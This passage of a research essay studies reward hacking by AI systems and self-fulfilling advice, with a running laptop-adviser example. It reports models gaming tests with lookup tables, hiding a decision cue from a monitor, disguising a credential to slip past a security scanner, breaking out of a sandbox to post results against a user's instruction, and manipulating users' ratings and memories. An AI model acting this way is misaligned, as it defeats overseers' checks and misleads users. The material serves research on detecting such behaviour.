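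The model's first step was to summarize an application without revealing nationality. A monitor, another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalized summaries that mentioned or alluded to it. In the second step the model saw only its own summary and decided whether to accept, earning 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not. Without nationality, the best available rule is to go by cash flow, which earns on average:

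0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Over five random seeds, the myopic arm reached a score of roughly 0.4 and the ordinary arm exceeded it. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1 in both arms, even though the ordinary arm scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality.

To test what the model's decisions depended on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the label the same. A model that ignores nationality should get the same reward either way. The myopic arm did, but the ordinary arm's reward fell sharply. Nationality was therefore affecting the ordinary arm's decisions, even though the monitor had passed the summaries and the second step had no access to the original application.

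One experiment shows that a monitor can miss what matters, but it provides little evidence that the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality taught the model to hide it. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the model for using nationality in its summaries. The model in the ordinary arm still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to leave nationality out before training.

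The hack needed little coordination between the two steps early in training but came to depend on it later. The researchers found this by having a frozen model make the decisions from the ordinary arm's summaries.

### How far the experiments reach

Because the arms differed only in how credit was assigned, the experiments are good evidence that passing credit back can cause a multi-step hack, even when each step also has its own score. They are weaker evidence about how often that happens elsewhere, because both tasks had only two steps and a built-in opportunity to hack. The test rater did not score coverage, and the loan data made nationality a perfect clue.

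In the coding experiment, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because Google had already trained it heavily on similar problems and it otherwise had little left to learn. Farquhar and colleagues believe this prompt affected training in subtle ways. They also report that without it, the ordinary arm still learned to hack while the myopic arm learned nothing new. So the prompt matters more to the finding that the myopic arm's code improved than to the finding that the ordinary arm's tests got worse.

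A further experiment, described in an appendix, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and both could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary training to find this arrangement. The agents did try versions of it, and their rewards rose, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under myopic training. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, which had two agents learning at once and much longer episodes. The result still shows that ordinary training does not always settle on a multi-step strategy that earns more.

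More replications would help. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a gridworld experiment from the same paper but not the two experiments with language models, and it leaves domains with real-world risks to future work.

### Frontier agents that cheat

Evaluators have since reported many cases of frontier agents cheating at tasks, often in a single step. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a customer-service model has to send customers a link for rating it, and can improve its average by leaving the link out when a customer is angry. The laptop adviser would have the same opportunity if its operator let it send out its own 30-day questionnaires. In another of the eight settings, a model invents a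 summary of an article that is missing from its files. Every frontier model they tested exploited the scoring at least occasionally in most of the settings.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate case. It gave coding agents visible tests that each checked one feature, then graded the finished programs on hidden tests that combined features. One task was to build a compiler for the C programming language. OpenAI's Codex agent instead wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. The program passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex took many actions to build it, but this is a single-step hack if each submitted program counts as a step. A reviewer who opened the program would see the problem at once.

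Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts discarded this compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

Other cases do need several steps. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. Such a submission gains little until a later one uses what it revealed, so this looks like a multi-step hack. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. That also takes two steps, finding the code and then using it, but anyone who reads the first step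 can see that the model is cheating.

METR's headline measure, the *50% time horizon*, depends heavily on how METR counts the cheating. This measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model can do.

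OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest multi-step case. OpenAI was internally testing a model built to work alone for long periods. Asked to solve a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to recover them from the evaluation system. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised its login credential in several stages until the scanner no longer caught it. The model openly told the user in its comments that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI comments that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

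It would be a stretch to call a second incident involving the same model reward hacking. A user told the model to post its benchmark results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and made the public submission. This took many steps and the user had not allowed it, but OpenAI does not report that it raised any score.

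A hack that takes many steps can still fail. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned any reward.

### Whether outcome reward caused the cheating

For most of these cases, the published record doesn't show what caused the behaviour. METR doesn't claim that training on outcomes led GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, and notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

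OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer. Forgotten instructions may therefore explain some of its long-running model's behaviour, which OpenAI does not attribute to outcome reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among the developments that underscored the growing risks of capable systems, but its inclusion there is not evidence about the role of outcome reward.

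Comparing models before and after training gives better evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had created the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning, which included math and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The second model exploited the scoring more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

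These figures support a link between training on checkable results and cheating, but they don't show what causes it. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, or it may have taught a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't separate the two without access to the training environments. Some of the earlier models also couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers also report a more direct attribution by Anthropic, which traced Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code for particular test cases partly to rewards for doing so in training, but that habit needs only one step. None of this work compares frontier agents trained with and without credit passing between steps, so the evidence that credit passing is a cause still comes mainly from the two small experiments.

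### Signs to look for

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a measured reward that rises during training while an independent measure falls. The laptop adviser's operator could compare 30-day ratings with export times recorded on the computers of users who agree to share them. If ratings improve as exports get slower, the adviser is probably changing what users expect.

A gap between the two measures can also have an innocent cause. Some agents in the SpecBench experiments built databases whose features worked separately but failed in combination. One passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate. Gaps also tended to be larger on larger programs, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. Tracking both measures from the start of training therefore helps, because an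 agent that is merely weak should usually improve or hold steady on the independent measure as its reward rises.

A score above the honest maximum is stronger evidence, but a designer has to know that maximum, which was 0.4 in the loan experiment. An operator could test the adviser on simulated users who can't afford any adequate laptop. If honest advice can earn at most a 3 from these users and the adviser averages 4.5, the operator should look for an explanation.

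The swap test also works for advice. The operator can keep a user's workload and budget fixed and change only how much the user seems to know about computers. If the adviser recommends the heavy laptop to experts and the slim one to beginners, it may be basing its choice on how easy the user is to persuade.

Evaluators can test whether a hack depends on several steps by replacing one step with an honest version and scoring the run again. In the coding experiment, they would run the model's code against tests written by an engineer. With the adviser, a person could handle the day-10 chat. If the advantage disappears, the score depended on the replaced step.

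Early steps in a task can also change before the reward curves show anything unusual. The ordinary arm's tests had already become narrower at 300 to 400 training steps, which Farquhar and colleagues think may have been the first sign of the hack. An operator can compare the adviser's early steps before and after outcome training to see whether it now asks fewer questions or suggests easier tests.

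Few alarms from a monitor offer little reassurance, since the loan monitor raised almost none in either arm. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's checks could catch worse behaviour. It also said it could become more concerned if later models showed far less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A monitor should at least read whole runs. OpenAI built one that does, and when the company replayed tasks on which its long-running model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones had.

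## Checking whether advice makes itself come true

A monitor that reads whole runs can catch an adviser disguising a login credential. The monitor helps less when the advice itself brings about the result that determines the score, because every message can look like ordinary encouragement. Suppose the laptop adviser says how things will go, and its operator rewards it if the results match 30 days later. The adviser can raise its score by learning more about laptops and users, or by influencing the results.

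*Self-fulfilling advice* is a prediction or recommendation that helps bring about the result that determines its score. For example, an AI system can predict that the user will still own the slim laptop in a month, then talk them out of returning it when it overheats. It can say that the alternatives are no better, so that the user never tries one. It can also recommend a goal that almost anyone would meet, such as exporting one short clip a week, and forecast success. This differs from changing what users say about a result, because the user does keep the laptop and export the clips.

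Researchers call the wider problem *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term for cases where making a prediction can change reality, and focuses on predictions that change what they predict. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this effect is common when predictions are about people, and it is sometimes intended, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

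*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an AI system to identify future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. Scoring the system on whether its predictions match results penalizes it when people prevent the predicted harm. If the adviser warns that the slim laptop will delay a film, and the user borrows a faster machine and finishes on time, the adviser loses reward even though its advice was good.

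### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a score based on the probability they announced and the outcome. S(p, q) is the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q. The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p, so that no announcement has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a lower expected score.

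Squared error, also called the Brier score, is a strictly proper rule. The loss is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the event has probability q, the expected loss is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, which is 0 when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is the event's unpredictability, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain event. A forecaster who can't affect the event can reduce only the error, by being honest. If the announcement changes q, the forecaster can also reduce the unpredictability, and may gain by accepting some error to do so.

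### An adviser that gains by being wrong

Suppose a user asks the adviser whether they can finish editing a short film within 30 days. If the adviser says the chance of success is p, the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, because the user works more hours when confident and gives up when discouraged. The operator scores the adviser by squared error.

| Announced p | True chance of success | Expected loss |
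|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An announcement of 0.5 is the only one that matches the chance it produces, but it has the highest expected loss, 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 gives the lowest expected loss, 0.20, even though both announcements are wrong and influence the outcome. For example, when the adviser announces certain success, a fifth of users still fail.

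Announcing 0 and announcing 1 also score equally well, although 20% of users finish their films after hearing 0 and 80% after hearing 1. A small change can favor the announcement that leads fewer users to finish. If the film is slightly harder, so that the chance of finishing is 0.15 + 0.6p, the expected penalty is 0.25 for announcing 1 and 0.15 for announcing 0. The honest forecast would be 0.375, but an adviser seeking the best score would tell users that they have no chance, and only 15% of them would finish.

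### How general the problem is

The example fits the *drift* model in Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022). In this model, an event has some underlying chance, and announcing a forecast moves the actual chance part of the way from there toward the forecast. The film has an underlying chance of 0.5, and the announcement closes 60% of the gap. Chan proves that if the underlying chance is anything other than 0, 0.5 or 1, no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy. The forecaster gains by overstating the underlying chance when it is above 0.5 and understating it when it is below.

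At exactly 0.5, under squared error, an honest announcement scores best if the strength of the influence is below half and worst if it is above half.

Chan's *reversion* model covers the opposite reaction, in which an extreme forecast makes an event less predictable. For example, if a forecaster calls an election nearly certain, the favourite's supporters may stay at home. Forecasters then gain from the opposite bias, reporting probabilities closer to 0.5 than the true ones. An operator who doesn't know how users react therefore can't correct the forecasts just by making them less extreme.

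*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) allows the world to respond to forecasts in almost any way. It calls a forecast a *fixed point* if it equals the forecaster's belief about the event once the forecast is out, as 0.5 does for the film. The paper shows that for any strictly proper scoring rule, some worlds have exactly one fixed point and yet another forecast scores better, even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how smoothly the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme.

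They also estimated the size of the error by simulating 948 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes. When forecasts were scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the distance between the two lists of five numbers. These are toy worlds with a linear response, so the figure is only a first indication of how large errors might be with real users.

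### Why two outcomes are easier than three

A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. Plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against the event's probability gives a curve. Its slope measures how much the forecaster gains by shifting that probability, and its curvature measures how much the forecaster loses by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the slope, divided by the curvature.

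With two outcomes, a forecast is a single number p, and an exponential curve keeps the ratio of slope to curvature small everywhere. If the slope is e^(Kp), the curvature is K·e^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K for every p. If the influence has a known limit, the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle and the curve becomes a bowl. To keep the ratio small in every direction, the bowl's contour lines would have to bend tightly everywhere. But a bowl that covers the whole triangle has some wide contours, which bend gently. This argument is informal, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. They also show that when influence is weak, the best possible guarantee is roughly proportional to the strength of that influence.

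An operator could therefore ask only yes-or-no questions, but the exponential rule weights errors very unevenly. For an influence of 0.6, keeping the announcement within one percentage point of the truth requires a K of 60, and a small error near a probability of 2/3 then counts about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 1/2. A model trained on such scores might forecast poorly around 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same drawback.

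Accuracy also doesn't determine which result the forecaster brings about. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that publishing any of them makes the probability of a run match the forecast. The expected squared error is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for the other two. A perfectly accurate AI could therefore score well by announcing a 90% chance of a run, which would make a run likely.

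### Seeking the best score or seeking a fixed point

Some training methods lead to fixed points without a special scoring rule. They adjust the forecast to fit results already observed, then collect new results and repeat, so the adviser never gets credit for changing the results. If the adviser starts by telling every film-maker that success is certain, 80% succeed, so the operator retrains it to forecast 80%. The success rate then falls to 68%, and in the following rounds to about 61% and 56%, approaching 50%.

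Reinforcement learning can instead train an adviser to influence the result. If each sampled announcement goes to a user and that user's result determines the reward, training strengthens whichever announcements received higher rewards, including those that did so by changing the result. Two operators could therefore use the same data and squared-error score, yet one could end up with an adviser that outputs 0.5 and the other with an adviser that outputs 0 or 1.

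A fixed-point forecast is honest but may not be useful. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that learning algorithms can efficiently find calibrated forecasts no matter how the forecasts affect outcomes. If forecasts are calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible squared error, as the film forecast of 0.5 does. Calibration is therefore a poor test for self-fulfilling advice, because someone who sees only that the results agree with the forecasts might conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

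### Scoring only predictions that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the incentive to influence events through answers by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, the answer from their *counterfactual oracle* is hidden from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of 0, and its episode ends before people read the answer. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

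A prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it can be wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw the prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, which would have come true if published, was 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

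The method also needs a result to observe when the answer is hidden. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment anyway. This seriously limits the method for advisers, because users may never follow a recommendation they don't see. An operator could partly avoid this problem by showing the recommendation and hiding only the forecast of its outcome. The operator could then safely reward the forecast, as long as that reward does not also train the choice of recommendation. Otherwise the adviser could increase its reward by recommending whatever has the easiest outcome to predict.

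The automatic scoring system must also resist manipulation, and nobody may respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the second answer could influence the event. Learning is also slow, because an operator that hides one forecast in a hundred needs a hundred chats for each score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the world model an agent uses for planning. Every user gets an answer, but the agent must plan with such a model, and a language model trained directly on rewards may not do so.

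### Paying a fixed amount and auditing

Chan proposes paying the forecaster the same amount whatever the outcome and deducting a penalty if an audit finds a misreport. The expected penalty grows with the gap between the announced probability and the underlying one. The forecaster gains nothing by influencing the outcome, because the payment no longer depends on it.

Adding audits to squared error works less well. In the film example, where the underlying chance is 0.5, honesty becomes the best choice once the expected penalty for announcing 0 or 1 exceeds 0.05. If the underlying chance is 0.6, no finite penalty removes the bias completely. Chan's formula then gives a best announcement of 0.8 when the expected penalty is half the squared misreport, and about 0.61 when the penalty is ten times as large.

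An auditor needs some knowledge of the underlying chance to detect a misreport. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. Deducting a number from a training reward is easy, so getting the auditor the necessary knowledge seems harder. An auditor who could already judge each user's chances might not need the adviser's forecast.

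### Making predictors compete

A user could instead ask what would happen under each choice before choosing. These *conditional* forecasts don't solve the problem if there is only one forecaster. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example in which one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened under the chosen action. If it is honest, the user picks the better action and the expected score is about −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the user picks the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

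Hudson's solution, published in December 2024, is to use two or more predictors and score each by subtracting the others' average score from its own. The user takes the action with the best forecast from any predictor. Suppose one predictor gives a false forecast for the better action and the other honestly forecasts 50%. The user still picks the better action, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is about 0.22 below the honest one's. A predictor also gains nothing by steering the user toward a more predictable action, because that makes the other predictors' forecasts easier too. Hudson proves that when the user chooses this way, every equilibrium leads to the user's preferred action and honest forecasts about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can do this.

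This works only if the forecasts are conditional on what the user does. Suppose two advisers compete with unconditional forecasts about the film, and the user hears only one adviser. If that adviser forecasts 1 and the other forecasts 0.5, their expected losses are 0.20 and 0.25, so the adviser that exaggerates wins.

Describing the actions precisely also matters. In Hudson's example, a forecast about a choice of restaurant can still influence which dish someone orders. Similarly, a forecast about a choice of laptop can influence how long the user keeps using it. Hudson shows that a user can search a very large set of detailed actions efficiently, but the main proofs assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities.

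Hudson ran experiments in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately allowed training to reward predictions for their effect on which action was chosen. With ordinary scoring, the model's forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the user's benefit levelled off. Both the user's benefit and accuracy across all actions kept rising with zero-sum scoring. This supports the mechanism in a simple setting, and Hudson leaves tests on real-world data to future work.

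### Language models trained on real forecasts

Researchers have recently trained language models on many real events, but mostly in ways that rule out self-fulfilling forecasts. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) ranked pairs of a model's own forecasts by closeness to the known outcome, then fine-tuned the model on the rankings. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, most of them synthetic. Its best system made a $52 profit from simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Because the bets were simulated, they moved no prices.

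In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on 5,120 questions about events that had already happened. The model saw only news from before each question's cutoff date, and its reward was the logarithmic score. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The researchers describe the outcomes as independent of the model, which is true for past events. They did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment.

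In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), the model searches for its own evidence during training. The researchers used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and filtered out information published after each question's cutoff. On 265 questions, the trained model had an error of 0.254, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Its forecasts couldn't affect the events either, because they were already over.

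In live training, a model forecasts an event before it happens, so the forecast could affect the outcome if people acted on it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast events one evening, collected the outcomes the next, and used squared error as the reward. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate. However, the system stores the forecasts until it scores them, and the paper describes no audience for them. Some questions are also about things no one can influence, such as the next day's highest temperature in Dallas. The paper's discussion of limitations covers prediction markets and late outcomes, but not forecasts that change events.

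These studies provide good evidence that outcome reward can improve forecasting, but almost none about what happens when users act on the forecasts being rewarded. Hudson suggests that even a model trained only on historical data might start to use its influence once it is deployed and knows it has some. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues for much larger training runs, calls for research on cases such as an AI forecast of recession that unsettles investors.

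The same paper warns that overfitting alone (learning the quirks of the training examples) can push forecasts toward 0% or 100% during outcome training. Extreme forecasts are therefore only a weak sign that an adviser has learned to influence results.

### Withholding a random share of the advice

A more direct test is to withhold some advice at random. The adviser makes a forecast for every user, the operator records it, and a random draw then decides whether the user sees it. The adviser must not know the draw. The operator compares users with the same forecast who did and did not see it, using results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a finished film exists on day 30. These numbers are invented:

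| Forecast | Success when shown | Success when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 35% |

Among users with a forecast of 90%, 65% succeeded when the forecast was hidden and 80% when it was shown. Showing it closed 15 of the 25 points between the hidden rate and the forecast, so the influence is 0.6, as in the film example. The forecasts of 10% give the same figure. The forecasts of 50% are of little use for estimating the influence, because they already match the hidden rate.

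Good advice should change results, so influence alone is no reason to reject the adviser. Encouragement helped the users in the top row, while discouragement probably stopped some in the bottom row from finishing a film they could have finished. The operator should therefore also compare how well users in the two groups achieved their original goals, and record each goal before the chat so that the adviser can't substitute an easier one. If showing forecasts makes results match them better without helping users achieve more, the adviser is mainly making its users predictable. Repeating the comparison with the model from before outcome training shows whether that training increased the effect.

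To test recommendations as well as forecasts, the operator needs something to recommend to the other users. For an oracle that chooses a research project to fund from a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from that list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice does. The laptop adviser's operator could recommend a randomly chosen machine from a list of suitable ones to some users, but should not withhold warnings about safety or serious financial loss.

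The test needs roughly 400 users in each group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points around a 50% success rate, by the usual statistical standards, and about 1,600 in each group to detect a difference of 5 points. If users share their forecasts with each other, the influence will look smaller than it is. The test is hardest to run on public forecasts, because a forecast of recession, for example, reaches a whole economy at once. In that case the operator can only randomize which forecasts to publish, and it may take years to collect enough of them.

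## Checking whether users' later reports can be shaped

Withholding some advice at random works well when the operator can check the result directly, as with a finished film. For most advice, the operator must rely on the user's report. Even a rating given after 30 days is a judgment, and the adviser can influence how the user makes it. Such influence is a form of *feedback tampering*, changing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task better.

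A simple formula shows where that influence can enter. Suppose a user compares the month they remember, m, with the standard they hold it to, s, both on a scale from 1 to 5:

rating = 4 + m − s

Ratings range from 1 to 5, and a month that just meets the user's standard earns a 4. The user with the slim laptop remembers a month worth 2 and wanted one worth 4, so they give a 2. If the adviser lowers the user's standard to 1, the same month earns a 5. If the standard stays at 4 but the adviser gets the user to remember a month worth 4, the rating is 4, as high as candid advice would earn. The operator then averages the ratings from users who answer, so the adviser can also gain by influencing who answers and when.

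### What the user compares the month with

The adviser's remark that every laptop runs hot lowers the user's expectations before the month begins. This is hard for a reviewer to police because an honest warning sounds the same. If exports do take an hour on any machine the user can afford, saying so is good advice. But an honest adviser gives the same forecast for a laptop whether or not it recommends buying it. The operator can therefore run two test chats about one laptop, with the adviser recommending it in the first and advising against it in the second. If the adviser calls the heat normal in the first chat and a serious fault in the second, it is managing expectations.

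The adviser can change the user's standard, which is their idea of what makes a month good, as well as their expectation, which is a forecast about one laptop. Suppose the user wanted to finish a film. Over several chats the adviser praises the pleasure of cutting short clips, and by day 30 the user sincerely rates the month by how much fun it was. The user may have learned something about what they like, so the designer has to decide which version of the user's preferences should count.

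### What the user remembers

The adviser can also recast what happened, for example by telling the user on day 25 that most of the exports went smoothly and that a software update caused the slow ones. If the user comes to remember the month that way, m rises even though the month was just as bad.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, measured how much a chatbot can alter what people remember. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, which lasted two and a half minutes. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera at the spot where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot. One group answered on a form and another answered a chatbot that followed a script.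 The third answered a language model that the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. The figures show how many of the five false details people remembered as real, on average:

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
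| Language model that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions on a form doubled the rate of false memories, and a language model that agreed with the answers raised it further. The effect persisted a week later. The gap between the language model group and the control group narrowed from about 26 points to 16, but only because the control group's memory got worse. The language model group also remained more confident in its false memories than the control group.

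Waiting longer before sending a questionnaire therefore may not remove the influence of an earlier chat. But these participants had watched a stranger's robbery once, while a laptop owner meets the slow exports every day and is probably harder to mislead about them. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment with 180 people, in which chatbots inserted small pieces of misinformation into a conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, this increased false memories and made people less confident in what they recalled correctly. The experiment tested only immediate recall of a single article that had no personal relevance to the participants.

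A user may remember every event correctly and still be misled about what caused it. The adviser can credit its recommendation for a finished film and blame the user's settings for a stalled export. Users can rarely check such claims, because they never see how the month would have gone with the other laptop. The adviser can therefore influence answers about how much it helped more easily than answers about how often the laptop overheated.

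### Who answers, and when

Suppose that 60 of 100 users would rate the advice 5 and the other 40 would rate it 2. The true average is 3.8, and the operator will see roughly that if half of each group answers. Now suppose the adviser is curt with users who complain, so that they leave and only a tenth of the 40 dissatisfied users answer. The operator then receives 30 fives and 4 twos, which average 4.65, even though no user's experience has improved and everyone who answered did so truthfully.

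The operator can remove this gain by counting each missing answer as a 1. The average is then 2.40 when half of each group answers and 2.24 when the adviser drives the unhappy users away. But this scoring rule rewards the adviser for pestering people until they reply.

The timing of the question matters because people generally judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 people hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in it for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. About two-thirds of the participants chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra.

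*Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a similar effect in a trial of 682 patients. For a random half, doctors briefly left the instrument in place at the end, which added a period of milder discomfort. Those patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others. Changing only the last few minutes produced this modest difference.

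An adviser that can choose when to send the questionnaire could wait until the user has just finished a project. A fixed date prevents that, but the adviser can still influence the user in the days before it. If training credits a day-29 chat with the day-30 rating, the adviser could learn to hold back an easy fix on day 3 and offer it on day 29, when it would raise the rating more.

### Contact between the advice and the questionnaire

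Most of these routes depend on the adviser talking to the user again before the questionnaire. Without further contact, the adviser has only one conversation in which to influence the report, before anyone knows how the month will go. It can lower expectations, but a general remark about hot laptops may not convince the user after a month of stalled exports. In a chat on day 25, the adviser can find out what went wrong, offer an explanation that fits, and leave the user little time to discover that it is false. Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't prevent this, as the earlier example of overlapping chats showed.

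Repeated conversations may also raise people's ratings of a model when nobody has trained the model to raise them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of earlier chats in one group, a summary of a questionnaire about the person in another, and no personal information in the third. In all three groups, people rated the model as more competent and more useful each day, felt closer to it, and grew more willing to take its advice. The ratings of competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, a small effect. Ratings of the appropriateness of its answers stayed flat.

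Familiarity may raise some ratings even if the answers get no better, or people may have learned to use the model well, making it more useful to them. The study can't separate these explanations, because no group went five days without chatting and the analysis left out people who dropped out. Regret about what people had shared or decided didn't differ between the groups, but all the groups had the same amount of contact, so this is little evidence about whether contact affects regret.

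By the end of the study, participants were also more accepting of people seeking friendship from chatbots and telling them intimate things, which suggests that users' standards for judging an adviser can change within a week. Participants whose model had chat summaries or no personal information also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, and someone who stops asking friends about laptops is less likely to learn that theirs is unsuitable.

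A user whose laptop overheats on day 10 needs help, so an operator can't ban all contact. It can have that help come from a person or from a separate system that isn't trained on the 30-day rating. The operator should also count reminders and notifications as contact if the adviser writes them.

### What simulated ratings taught a language model

Training on users' ratings can teach a model to manipulate the people who give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this in November 2024 with simulated users, which were other language models playing a person and rating each reply from 1 to 10. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that already had safety training, and tried four settings:

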